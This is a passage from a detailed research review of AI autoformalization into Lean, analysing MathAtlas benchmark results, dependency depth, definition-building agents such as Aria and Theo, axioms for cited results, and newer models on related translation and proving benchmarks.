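About 20.5% of MathAtlas entities, or roughly 10,700, cite another item by a number or a phrase such as "the previous lemma". Patel and colleagues do not break this figure down by type, so the share of the 43,000 definitions and statements that cite another item could be anywhere from about 2%, if all 10,000 or so proofs contain a citation, to about 25%, if none do. Proofs, which do not count towards the scores, probably cite other results more often than definitions or theorems do.

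Even if 25% of the correctly extracted items were impossible to translate, that would not explain the low scores. Faulty extraction already limits a perfect translator to about 93% on statements, and these items would lower the limit to about 70%. Leaving them out of the count would raise ReForm's score from 9.8% to about 13%.

The real effect is probably smaller, because many citations aren't needed to formalize the statement. An exercise that begins "Use Theorem 2.1 to show" usually states its conclusion in full, and the advice about the proof does not need translating. *Beyond Compilation* flagged 18 of its 227 textbook statements (8%) as false as written or missing context. Unexplained symbols lower the limit further, but Patel and colleagues do not report how many items have them.

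### Adding the preceding text

An obvious remedy is to show the model more of the book, but in Patel and colleagues' test, adding the 300 or 500 tokens just before each item lowered most scores. These are the main results for the two general models, without and with the added text:

| Task and model | Compiles | Faithful, of what compiles | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, gpt-oss-120b | 28.5% → 25.8% | 58.5% → 58.9% | 16.7% → 15.2% |
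| Definitions, gpt-oss-20b | 20.8% → 16.1% | 56.3% → 55.9% | 11.7% → 9.0% |
| Statements, gpt-oss-120b | 21.7% → 20.0% | 35.9% → 34.5% | 7.8% → 6.9% |
| Statements, gpt-oss-20b | 19.1% → 18.6% | 35.1% → 36.0% | 6.7% → 6.7% |

For gpt-oss-120b, these drops are smaller than the 2.9 and 1.9 points that the paper's text gives for the best model.

With the extra text, gpt-oss-120b did worse on definitions only because more of its code failed to compile. The judge accepted about the same share of the compiling code as it did without the extra text, so the model did not misread the definitions more often. The extra text may have prompted the model to write longer code, or to refer to objects from the earlier passage that it had not defined in Lean.

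Context may still be useful despite the test's result, because a few hundred words may not include the place where the author introduced a symbol, and textbook prose does not contain Mathlib's names for mathematical objects. Context written in Lean is more useful. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 619 statements from six research projects whose mathematicians had already written the surrounding theory in Lean. Supplying the earlier part of the Lean file, which contained the project's own definitions and variables, improved the results substantially.

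### Dependency depth and mass

Besides dependency depth, the length of an item's longest chain of earlier concepts, Patel and colleagues define dependency mass, the number of different entities in its tree. One proposition in the dataset refers to Dedekind rings, prime ideals and principal ideal rings. A simplified tree for it might look like this:

```
Proposition
├── Dedekind ring
│   ├── integral domain
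│   │   └── ring
│   └── prime ideal
│       └── ideal
│           └── ring
├── prime ideal
│   └── ideal
│       └── ring
└── principal ideal ring
    └── ideal
        └── ring
```

The longest chain runs from the proposition through Dedekind ring, prime ideal and ideal to ring. It has four links, so the depth is 4. Only seven of the tree's 13 entries are different, including the proposition itself, so the mass is 7. A theorem can have a large mass but a small depth. For example, a theorem that uses 20 unrelated basic concepts has a mass of 21 and a depth of 1.

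Entities in MathAtlas have an average depth of 30 and a median depth of 17, ranging from 0 to 80. The average is about 50 for entities from books on Lie algebras or quantum groups and about 6 for set theory and logic.

These numbers are approximate because errors in the automatic links accumulate along a chain. Wrong links also tend to increase the depth, because depth is measured along the longest chain.

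A translator may need to build fewer than 30 layers of theory for an item with a depth of 30. The chains continue down to the most basic concepts, but a translator can stop at the first one that Mathlib defines. Mathlib already has Dedekind rings, prime ideals and principal ideal rings, so the proposition above needs no new definitions.

Patel and colleagues found that the best systems were less likely to translate deeper items correctly. They tested the difference with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the depths of the correctly translated items with those of the rest. The test uses the largest gap between two curves:

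D = max |F₁(d) − F₂(d)|

Here F₁(d) is the share of correct items with a depth of at most d, and F₂(d) is the same share for incorrect items. The result was significant at p < 0.001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But with samples this large, a small gap is enough. For about 3,230 correct and 29,770 incorrect statements, the threshold is

1.95 × √((3,230 + 29,770) / (3,230 × 29,770)) ≈ 0.036

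A gap of about 4 percentage points would therefore pass the test. It establishes that depth and failure are linked, but gives little information about how strong the link is. It also treats the items as independent, although many come from the same book and share most of their prerequisites.

### The deepest items

MA-Hard, the subset with the deepest trees, better shows the size of the effect. It has roughly 600 statements and 100 definitions across 14 subjects, but most of them come from advanced areas such as algebraic geometry and Lie theory.

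The researchers report MA-Hard results for only two models. gpt-oss-120b translated 2.6% of the items correctly (about 18) and gpt-oss-20b 2.1% (about 15), so the difference between them means little. They report no MA-Hard result for ReForm, the best system on statements overall.

The next table compares gpt-oss-120b's results on MA-Hard, where its prompt contained examples, with its results on all statements with two such prompts:

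| Items | Compiles | Faithful, of what compiles | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements, random examples | 16.8% | 43.5% | 7.3% |
| All statements, graduate-level examples | 21.7% | 35.9% | 7.8% |
| MA-Hard | 14.6% | 17.8% | 2.6% |

The compilation rate on MA-Hard is only 2.2 points lower than in the first row, but the faithful share is less than half as high. The paper does not specify which examples the MA-Hard prompt used. Compared with the second row, the compilation rate is about a third lower and the faithful share is half as high. The 17.8% is imprecise because only about 100 translations compiled.

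Missing concepts could be the main difficulty even though the compilation rate did not collapse. Code that uses an undefined name does not compile, but a model can avoid the error by dropping a condition or inventing a crude definition. The code then compiles with the wrong meaning. The published figures do not show how often this happened.

### Definitions that Mathlib already has

The best model correctly translated 27.9% of the definitions that the researchers had matched to Mathlib and 16.8% of the others. These figures are consistent with the overall score of 20.3% in the paper's introduction, but not with the 16.7% in its main results, which is lower than the score for either group.

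Whichever run the figures come from, the 11-point gap does not measure the effect of Mathlib alone. Mathlib's contributors build it from the bottom up, so its concepts tend to be more elementary. Patel and colleagues point out that models have also probably seen Mathlib's own version of these concepts during training. Lean rejects a new definition whose name Mathlib already uses, which affects the gap in the opposite direction.

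The failure rate on the matched definitions is more informative. If Mathlib defines a concept, it also has everything that definition needs, so the model did not have to supply missing prerequisites for these items (leaving aside any wrong matches). It still failed on 72% of them, so gaps in Mathlib cannot be the main reason for those failures.

### Why deeper items fail more often

The apparent effect of depth could instead reflect differences between fields, because deep items are concentrated in a few fields and Patel and colleagues do not compare deep and shallow items within one field. The models may simply be worse at Lie theory than at logic. Proof tasks on AutoformBench provide some evidence against this explanation, since success there depended less on the field than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas. However, those models received the formal statement,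 and the benchmark's designers chose material with enough foundations in Mathlib for an agent to make progress, so a field with almost no foundations could still be harder.

Mathlib also covers some fields better than others. Browning and colleagues rated 207 recent *Annals* papers by how hard it would be to state their main results in Lean. They judged that 40 needed only existing definitions, while 30 depended on concepts that would take a major research project to formalize. They have stated results from 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics, but from none of the 16 on topological groups and Lie groups. They began with the easiest statements, so these counts are a guide to where Mathlib is strong. They describe theorems in areas including Lie theory and Kähler geometry as "often essentially impossible to even state right now". Lie theory is one of the main subjects in MA-Hard, so poor coverage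 is a likely reason for the low score on that subset.

Missing context may contribute too. An advanced book can define its notation in an early chapter and use it for hundreds of pages, so its later items would contain more symbols that are undefined there. Nobody has measured whether deep items in MathAtlas contain more undefined symbols.

The judge may also be less reliable on such material. On the research-level theorems in Han and colleagues' test, the judges accepted only 9.3% of the faithful translations. If CriticLean rejected faithful translations at a similar rate on MA-Hard, much of the fall in the faithful share could be measurement error. But the 85.4% of translations that did not compile never reached the judge. Its errors could explain much of the difference between MA-Hard and the rest of MathAtlas, but not most of the failures in either.

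To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare items whose prerequisites are all in Mathlib with items from the same field that have some prerequisites missing. They would also need to supply the missing context and have people label the results.

### Building the missing definitions first

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Aria*, describe an agent that writes missing definitions before it translates a statement. It works as follows:

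1. A language model lists the concepts that the statement uses directly.
2. The agent looks up each concept with the search engine LeanSearch, and the model picks the right Mathlib definition from the results or rejects them all.
3. If Mathlib lacks a concept, the model lists the concepts needed to define it, and the agent looks those up too. This continues until every chain ends in something Mathlib has.
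4. The agent then works back up. For each missing concept, the model writes a Lean definition, using the definitions it has just completed.
5. Lean compiles each definition. If there is an error, the model sees the message and tries again, up to 16 times.
6. Finally, the model writes the statement itself, with the same chance to make corrections.

One of its test cases is a conjecture in algebra that a certain kind of ring R has a module W (a structure on which R acts) such that every "system of parameters" for R is a "regular sequence" on W. The agent found regular sequences in Mathlib, but not systems of parameters, so it broke that concept down into ones that Mathlib has, including the dimension of a ring and its maximal ideal, and used them to write the definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering in a single reply, used the name `IsSystemOfParameters` as though Mathlib defined it, so its code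 did not compile.

Aria translated 44 of the 100 problems in FATE-X correctly, according to an automatic judge, and 6 of 14 conjectures, which people checked. The specialized model Goedel-Formalizer-V2 reached 24 on FATE-X with 128 attempts per problem and none of the conjectures. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of Aria one at a time:

| Version | FATE-X | Conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 44% | 42.9% |
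| Without corrections after errors | 14% | 0% |
| Without breaking down missing concepts | 38% | 7.1% |
| Without searching Mathlib | 43% | 0% |

On FATE-X, corrections mattered far more than building definitions. Without corrections, Aria scored below the 21% that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached with a single reply, perhaps because writing several definitions creates more opportunities for error. Removing the step that breaks down concepts hurt most on the conjectures, where successes fell from six to one. On FATE-H, a set of easier algebra problems, removing it lowered accuracy from 71% to 54%. The systems tested on MathAtlas could not correct their code either, which may have lowered their scores more than the gaps in Mathlib did.

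A new definition can also be wrong. In one case, Aria defined a "catenary ring", a ring whose chains of prime ideals meet a certain condition, but wrongly required the ring to be Noetherian as well. The theorem already assumed a Noetherian ring, so the mistake did not change its meaning, but it would have mattered if someone had reused the definition elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced only one failure on FATE-X to a faulty new definition. But their dependency trees there averaged only two or three layers, and errors could accumulate in larger projects. If each new definition had a 95% chance of being right, ten of them would all be right only about 60% of the time.

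### Declaring cited results as axioms

A system does not always have to prove a theorem that an author takes from elsewhere, because Lean's `axiom` keyword adds a statement without proof. Ren, Li and Qi (2026) used axioms in *MerLean* for results missing from Mathlib. Their agent formalized three quantum computing papers, one of which needed axioms for 9.1% of its 44 statements. One axiom was the Künneth formula, a standard result about combining two algebraic structures, which the paper had cited without proof. Ren and colleagues warn that an axiom should not be so advanced that it makes the main result trivial.

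Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, combine axioms with the construction of missing definitions. Their system, Theo, handles a research paper in these steps:

1. It extracts the main theorem, with the definitions and assumptions that the theorem needs.
2. It lists the concepts that Mathlib lacks and puts them in order of dependency.
3. For each concept, it collects well-known properties that a correct definition should have. Several agents write competing definitions and try to prove these properties.
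4. It keeps the best definition, judging by the share of properties proved, the apparent faithfulness and the length of the code. If none is good enough, it tries again.
5. It states the main theorem and breaks the proof into lemmas.
6. If a lemma is a result that the paper cites from earlier work, the system can declare it as an axiom. Language models then check that the axiom matches the cited result.

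The properties in step 3 work like software tests. If a definition of distance could not be used to prove that the distance from a point to itself is zero, the definition would probably be wrong. Aria has no comparable check, though one might have exposed the extra condition in its definition of "catenary ring".

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo on the main theorems of seven papers. Two needed no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and the others needed one to three. In an optional second phase, Theo also tries to prove the added axioms, tracing them back through earlier literature.

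One of the axioms was a bound that Theo could not prove, rather than a cited result. The main theorems in a paper by Huy Tuan Pham depended on this bound, and Theo found a counterexample to a lemma in the bound's published proof. Theo then assumed the bound and proved everything else. The main theorems may still be true, but the Lean code proves them only if the bound holds. A reader therefore has to check whether each axiom is an established theorem or a gap in the argument.

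A badly translated axiom is more dangerous than a badly translated theorem. Suppose that a system wants to assume the rule a − b + b = a and writes it for natural numbers:

```lean
axiom cited_rule (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a

example : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  have h := cited_rule 0 1
  omega
```

Since 0 − 1 is 0 for Lean's natural numbers, `h` means that 1 = 0. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, uses this contradiction to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The same mistake in a theorem ending in `sorry` would have made only that translation wrong, but in an axiom it means that no later proof can be trusted.

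Axioms help mostly with proofs, so they would do less for the statements and definitions that MathAtlas scores. They can help when a definition depends on a theorem. For example, the dimension of a vector space is the number of elements in any basis, which makes sense only because all bases have the same size. A translator without that theorem could assume it as an axiom. But no axiom can supply the system of equations in Example 5.1.11, which a translator has to get from the book.

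## Which models were tested and how newer ones translate statements

Unlike Aria and Theo, none of the systems tested on MathAtlas could search Mathlib, or write a missing definition and check it. They were also old by the standards of the field. The table shows when the paper introducing each system appeared.

| System | Size (billions of parameters) | Type | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 7 | specialized | October 2024 |
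| ATLAS-L | 8 | specialized | February 2025 |
| Kimina | 7 | specialized | April 2025 |
| gpt-oss | 20 and 120 | general | August 2025 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | 8 and 32 | specialized | August 2025 |
| ReForm | 8 | specialized | October 2025 |

ReForm, the newest model tested, was about seven months old when MathAtlas came out in May 2026. Newer models generally did better. Herald translated 1.5% of statements correctly, while ReForm, a model of similar size from a year later, translated 9.8% correctly.

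Anyone can download these models, and they take little compute to run. Patel and colleagues used a single Nvidia H200 graphics processor, and a run over the whole benchmark took between one and ten hours, depending on the model. Compiling the results took about five minutes, and judging them took one to two hours.

### Whether these models were state of the art

The MathAtlas abstract calls the tested systems both "strong baselines" and "state-of-the-art models". "State-of-the-art" fits ReForm if it means the best open model trained for formalization. *MathForm* (August 2026) compares ReForm with other specialized models on the FATE algebra problems. ReForm translated 53% of the problems in FATE-H correctly, while Herald, Kimina and two similar models translated between 4% and 15%.

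The description does not fit gpt-oss-120b, which had the best score on definitions. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a month before MathAtlas appeared. On LoCoBench, a newer benchmark described below, GPT-5.5 translated 25.0% of the theorem statements correctly, compared with 3.6% for gpt-oss-120b.

Patel and colleagues rejected GPT-5.2 as their main judge because it was closed and expensive, and they give no separate reason for not testing it as a translator. They also object to systems that break a statement into parts, because these systems rely on expensive closed models and use a lot of text.

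Using open models in a benchmark paper lets other groups repeat the experiment exactly and prevents a company from withdrawing a model halfway through. *Beyond Compilation* had this problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its two judges, which was no longer available when the researchers added new systems in October 2026.

Adding GPT-5.2 might not have changed the MathAtlas result much either. When limited to a single reply, it acceptably translated only about 21% of the easier statements in *Beyond Compilation*. Later models did far better on the same statements.

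### Lean versions and code that did not compile

Some of the MathAtlas translations that did not compile may have been correct for an older version of Lean or Mathlib. According to *Growing Mathlib* (2025), a paper on maintaining the library, when a definition is renamed, the old name usually still works for several months but triggers a warning. After that, code that uses the old name fails. A model that learned Lean from older code will keep writing the old name.

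*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists such changes among the common defects of Lean benchmarks. *Lean Pool* (2026), a paper about an archive of Lean projects, reports that a single upgrade stopped 44 of 59 projects from compiling. A project can contain thousands of lines, and one outdated name is enough to break it. A translated statement is less likely to break because it is usually a few lines long and uses only a few names.

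*FormalRx* (2026) is a better guide. It used Lean 4.24.0, the same version as MathAtlas. The researchers altered existing Lean statements to create 70,832 examples with errors of meaning, and 80.0% compiled. Many of the failures came from changes in Lean or Mathlib. For example, one statement used `Complex.abs` for the absolute value of a complex number, which current code writes as `‖z‖`. Even if such changes caused every failure, they would have broken only a fifth of the statements.

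Suppose that the same share of ReForm's otherwise valid translations broke on MathAtlas. Without the version problem, its compilation rate and its score would both be higher by a factor of 1/0.8:

- compiles: 19.0% ÷ 0.8 ≈ 23.8%
- correct: 9.8% ÷ 0.8 ≈ 12.3%

ReForm would still have failed on nearly 88% of statements. The true effect could be larger if ReForm's training data was older than the statements in *FormalRx*. Patel and colleagues do not report which Lean versions the models were trained on.

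Models also use names that have never existed. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) examined translations of undergraduate problems from a corrected version of ProofNet. Depending on the model, between 34% and 50% of the compilation failures came from outdated or invented names that were missing from the installed version of Mathlib. For example, a model wrote `SimpleGroup` instead of `IsSimpleGroup`.

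The difficulty of the mathematics matters much more than the version. In the *MathForm* comparison, 99% of ReForm's translations compiled on FormalMATH-Lite, an easier set of problems, but only 45% compiled on FATE-X, the hardest algebra set.

### Newer models on university textbooks

The October 2026 version of *Beyond Compilation* includes two models from 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its 227 statements come from four free textbooks: 97 from abstract algebra, 63 from topology, 48 from real analysis and 19 from complex analysis. Only the complex analysis book is for graduate students, and it is for a first course. The material is therefore easier than most of MathAtlas, and Mathlib covers a much larger share of it than of MathAtlas.

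A translation passes if it compiles and both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, give it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning. To test this rule, three people graded translations that Aristotle, an AI prover, produced for 59 randomly chosen statements. The majority agreed with the rule on 54 of them, or 91.5%. Accepting every translation would have matched the majority about 80% of the time. The majority considered 44 of the 46 translations the rule accepted to be faithful, as well as 3 of the 13 it rejected.

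The reviewers often disagreed with one another. One exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks like a literal translation, but it is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity. The three reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2, while GPT-5.2 scored it 6 and Gemini scored it 10.

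The table shows results for some of the systems. GPT-5.2 was the only judge because Gemini was unavailable for the two newest models. All the systems shown answered in a single reply except the agent in the fourth row.

| System | Compiles | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Herald 7B | 21.6% | 10.1% |
| Kimina 7B | 33.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 87.2% | 59.0% |
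| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% |

GPT-5.2 rarely wrote valid Lean without tools, but when it did, the judge accepted the translation 87% of the time. The judge was also GPT-5.2, although Gemini accepted nearly all of the same translations. The judge accepted fewer than half of the translations by Herald and Kimina that compiled. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote valid Lean almost every time, and did better without tools than GPT-5.2 did with them. The textbooks are public, so both models may have been trained on them.

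### What the judge rejected

GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiling translations by the two newest models, 25 by Astra and 29 by Opus 5.5. The researchers had agents running Opus 5.5 review each rejection with access to Lean and the textbooks, and then had GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, check the agents' conclusions.

The review found only 4 translation errors, 1 by Astra and 3 by Opus 5.5. It attributed 32 of the other rejections to the judge, 11 to a defective textbook statement, and the remaining 7 to the judge, the textbook statement, or both. The judge gave two identical translations grades of 10 and 2. In another case, it mistook a product of two swaps for the inverse of the intended permutation, although Lean confirmed that the product was the permutation itself.

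Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own translations, which is an obvious weakness, but some of the evidence does not depend on a model's opinion. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected a nearly identical one by the other model, and Lean proved the two equivalent in nine of them. The researchers also tested the review on 69 earlier rejections that people had labelled. It found 47 of the 57 real errors, so it probably missed few among the 54.

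The remaining mistakes can be subtle. In the clearest real error, Opus 5.5 had to count the groups of a given size, treating groups with the same structure as one. Its code described many possible multiplications on the same set of numbers, but when it compared two of these groups, Lean automatically used the default multiplication on those numbers for both. All the groups counted as the same, so the statement was false for groups of size 4.

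Nobody reviewed the translations by Astra and Opus 5.5 that the judge accepted. In human audits of other systems, 111 of 116 accepted translations were faithful. If that rate also holds for these two models, and if every rejection was right, each translated about 80% of the statements correctly. If instead every acceptance was right and the review of the rejections was right, Astra translated about 94% correctly and Opus 5.5 about 95%.

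The judge's rejections were correct much more often for weaker systems. In the same kind of review, translation errors accounted for 44 of Kimina's 46 rejections and 23 of Herald's 26. The weaker systems made many obvious errors, such as statements that are true whatever their terms mean, or definitions consisting only of `True`. Judge errors are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Herald's and Kimina's low scores on MathAtlas.

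### How much each tool helped

The agent in *Beyond Compilation* could request a first draft from Herald, search for names in Mathlib and on the web, and run its code through Lean to see the error messages. The table shows the results for every combination of these tools. Each cell gives the share of statements that compiled, followed by the share that both judges accepted:

| Other tools | Without Lean's error messages | With Lean's error messages |
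|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% / 19.8% | 89.4% / 55.9% |
| Herald drafts | 28.6% / 24.7% | 91.2% / 53.7% |
| Search | 48.0% / 35.2% | 83.3% / 58.1% |
| Both | 53.3% / 37.0% | 87.2% / 57.7% |

On average, error messages raised the share of accepted translations by 27.2 percentage points and search raised it by 8.5. Herald's drafts added 1.0 point, which could be chance. Search alone doubled the compilation rate, which is further evidence that wrong names are a major cause of failure. Search helped much less when the agent could also see Lean's errors, because an error message already shows that a name is wrong.

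Much of the code that the agent got to compile with the help of error messages had the wrong meaning, partly because of how the agent was designed. The prompt asked the agent to check the meaning before finishing, but the program ended the run as soon as Lean accepted the code. If the agent had simplified a statement to get rid of an error, it had no further chance to notice that the meaning had changed.

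When the agent could see error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations it finished in one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 or more. Hard statements take more steps, so this does not show that the extra steps made the translations worse.

The best combination succeeded on 58.1% of the statements, but at least one of the eight succeeded on 77.1%. A system that made several attempts and could recognize the best one would do much better. Recognizing it is hard because, in most cases where the all-tools agent failed on a statement that another combination got right, the agent's translation had compiled.

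These results do not show how much access to Lean would have raised the scores on MathAtlas. The agent's instructions prohibited new definitions, which is reasonable for a topology exercise whose concepts are in Mathlib. Many MathAtlas items would be impossible to formalize under that rule.

### AIProver and LoCoBench

*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more advanced material. Its benchmark, LoCoBench, has 771 test items with no public Lean version. Of these, 700 come from the library of the Mizar proof assistant and 71 from a research-level textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic connected with the theory of computation. The agents had to translate both the theorem and its proof.

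The Mizar library is written in formal code, so Claude Opus 4.8 first translated each theorem and proof into English. CriticLean, the judge used for MathAtlas, compared the English with the code, and Opus revised it until CriticLean approved. The median theorem has 283 words, compared with 22 in ProofNet, because the English includes the definitions the theorem needs. The researchers also added the necessary notation to each textbook item. LoCoBench items are therefore much less likely than MathAtlas items to depend on an unexplained symbol or an earlier example.

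Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged the meaning of each Lean theorem. Each compared it with the Mizar original and, separately, with the English, and a theorem was correct only if it passed all four comparisons. The textbook items had no Mizar original, so they had to pass only the two comparisons with the English. Each system had four attempts at every item, and one success was enough:

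| System | Compiles | Correct statement | Correct statement and complete proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 34.0% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Kimina 7B | 58.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.4% | 23.1% | 23.0% |
| Codex | 97.0% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code | 92.2% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100.0% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

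The first four systems answered in a single reply. Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 5. The last two columns are almost the same for the agents, so an agent that stated a theorem correctly nearly always supplied a complete proof. On about half of the items where Claude Code produced code that compiled, none of the four attempts contained a correct statement.

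AIProver is a specialized system that a general coding agent can call on for help with Lean. It combines a language model with a harness, the program that determines when the model writes code, searches for facts or runs Lean. The model is based on Leanstral-1.5, an open model with 119 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. Jana and colleagues trained it by rewarding its attempts at theorems that already had a Lean version. A complete proof of the wrong theorem earned 0.30, an unfinished proof of the right theorem earned 0.50, and a complete proof of the right theorem earned at least 0.90. This scoring discouraged the model from replacing a difficult theorem with an easier one.

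The researchers also improved the harness, using a coding agent that studied the failures, rewrote the harness and tested the new version on 300 training items. The agent based later changes on versions that had raised the average reward, but it could also see which changes had failed. The researchers alternated rounds of this search with further training of the model.

When Claude Code or Codex uses AIProver, the work proceeds as follows:

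1. The coding agent reads the text and lists the definitions, the parts of the theorem with their exact assumptions, and the steps of the proof. It also settles ambiguities, such as which kind of number a variable stands for.
2. It sends the whole problem to AIProver, which makes four separate attempts. In each one, AIProver can take up to 200 turns, running Lean as it goes.
3. The coding agent checks whether the files that compile have the right meaning, and accepts the first that does.
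4. If none does, it corrects the statement and writes an outline in which every lemma ends in `sorry`. AIProver works on the missing proofs separately, and the coding agent puts the results together.
5. The coding agent checks the finished file again, both for validity and for meaning.

The third step directly addresses the weakness of the agent in *Beyond Compilation*, which stopped as soon as its code compiled.

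The rise from 41.9% to 79.8% overstates AIProver's distinctive contribution, because Claude Code and Codex had no access to Lean when run alone. Numina-Lean-Agent, an earlier system that also gives a coding agent Lean tools, reached 72.5% with Claude Code, 7.3 points below AIProver. With Codex, the gap was larger, with AIProver at 62.4% and Numina-Lean-Agent at 44.5%. On items from logic, set theory and related fields, the two systems were nearly equal with Claude Code, at 70.7% and 70.1%.

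gpt-oss-120b had a lower score on LoCoBench than on the statements in MathAtlas, where it got 7.8% right, even though LoCoBench allowed four attempts. A set of problems can therefore defeat gpt-oss-120b almost completely and still be largely within reach of a 2026 agent. This does not mean that the same agent would reach 80% on MathAtlas. The LoCoBench items are longer and require proofs, which may be why gpt-oss-120b did so badly, but they also supply the context that many MathAtlas items lack. According to Jana and colleagues, Mathlib has the foundations for the Mizar theorems, though not the theorems themselves.

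### No published MathAtlas score for a 2026 frontier model

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any other 2026 frontier model on translating MathAtlas statements. Feng and colleagues used Astra on some MathAtlas items, but only to judge existing translations.

Results on other benchmarks cannot establish how newer models would score on MathAtlas. Herald and Kimina are the only systems with scores on both MathAtlas and *Beyond Compilation*. Herald scored 10.1% on the easier statements and 1.5% on MathAtlas, while Kimina scored 12.4% and 2.3%. If Astra's 83.3% fell by the same factors, it would score between 12% and 15% on MathAtlas. If the factors applied instead to the odds of success (correct translations per incorrect one), it would score between 40% and 45%. The data do not favour either method, and the two benchmarks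 used different judges.

Cost does not explain why nobody has run the test, at least for single replies. To create training data, Jana and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write Lean statements and proofs for 18,747 theorems, with one chance to correct each. This cost $1,101.50, or about 6 cents per theorem. At that rate, running a model on all of the roughly 43,000 definitions and statements in MathAtlas would cost about $2,500, and running it on MA-Hard would cost about $40, though longer replies would raise both figures. Claude Code with AIProver cost $1.55 per attempt, so it would cost about $67,000 for the whole benchmark but about $1,100 for MA-Hard.

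## Proving theorems whose formal statement is given

Nobody has published a MathAtlas score for the newest models, but researchers have tested many of them on a related task. People state a theorem in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the model has to supply the proof. Lean then checks the proof, so no judge has to decide whether two statements mean the same thing.

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a public leaderboard for this task, includes a problem about functions on the positive real numbers. The model has to prove that some bounded continuous function f tends to 0 as x grows, although the integral of |f|ᵖ is infinite for every p > 0. The Lean statement takes six lines. The proof printed with it takes 66 lines and uses f(x) = 1/log(x + 2). A logarithm grows more slowly than any power of x, so for each p there is a constant C such that, for x > 2,

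(log(x + 2))ᵖ ≤ C·x, and therefore f(x)ᵖ ≥ 1/(C·x)

The integral of 1/x from 2 to infinity is infinite, so the integral of fᵖ is too. Many of the 66 lines establish facts that a mathematician would leave out, such as that log 2 is positive. Lean would have rejected the whole proof if any step had been invalid.

The grader still has to decide what counts as a proof. All the benchmarks below reject proofs containing `sorry`, but their other rules differ. The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, so a proof that uses it relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Vals AI used to reject such proofs but now accepts them, because its instructions had never prohibited them. The change altered seven models' scores by one problem each.

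The people who write the statements can also make mistakes, which strong provers sometimes expose. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 236 problems listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of research problems stated in Lean. The agent settled eight. It also disproved several statements that did not express the intended conjecture, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing assumption.

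### From 0% to 90% on FATE-X

In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) collected algebra problems at three levels and had Lean specialists write the formal statements. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate exams, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or above. For 38% of the FATE-X problems, the specialists also had to write definitions that Mathlib lacked. Aria's developers used FATE-H and FATE-X to test translation into Lean, but in *FATE* the models received the Lean statements and had to prove them.

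Each model had 64 attempts at every problem and received no feedback from Lean. The best result was 62.7% on FATE-M and 3% on FATE-H, and no model proved anything in FATE-X. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they were given and 21% of the FATE-X problems. They wrote in ordinary language and had two and a half hours for five problems.

The models usually worked out a proof in ordinary language before writing any Lean, and experts graded some of these informal proofs. DeepSeek-R1, a general model, was right on 71% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X in a single attempt, but without seeing its errors it produced no valid Lean proof in 64 attempts. The experts examined the Lean versions of its 71 correct arguments for FATE-H. None departed from the informal argument, but in 70 the model had invented or misused something from Mathlib, and in 70 it showed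 a poor grasp of Lean's syntax or types.

Later systems did much better:

| Published | System | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Best model in *FATE* | 3% | 0% |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 80% | 33% |
| February 2026 | AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 24% |
| October 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 90% |

AxProverBase and h1 are simple agents that write a proof, read Lean's output and try again. The models also improved over this period, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from this method.

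*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson et al., 2026), which introduced AxProverBase, tested the effect of the agent's workflow separately. On 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, several strong models proved only about 5% with 20 independent attempts and no feedback. The researchers then added parts of the agent one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5. Showing the model its previous attempt and Lean's error messages helped most, followed by letting it keep notes on earlier failures, and then letting it search Mathlib.

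Moalla and colleagues compared agents built around one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model solved 63 of the FATE-X problems in Claude Code with the usual tools, 73 when they gave Claude Code their own prompt and Lean tools, and 83 in h1. h1 did better partly because it keeps the model working after a failed proof, whereas in Claude Code the model can stop.

### FormalProofBench

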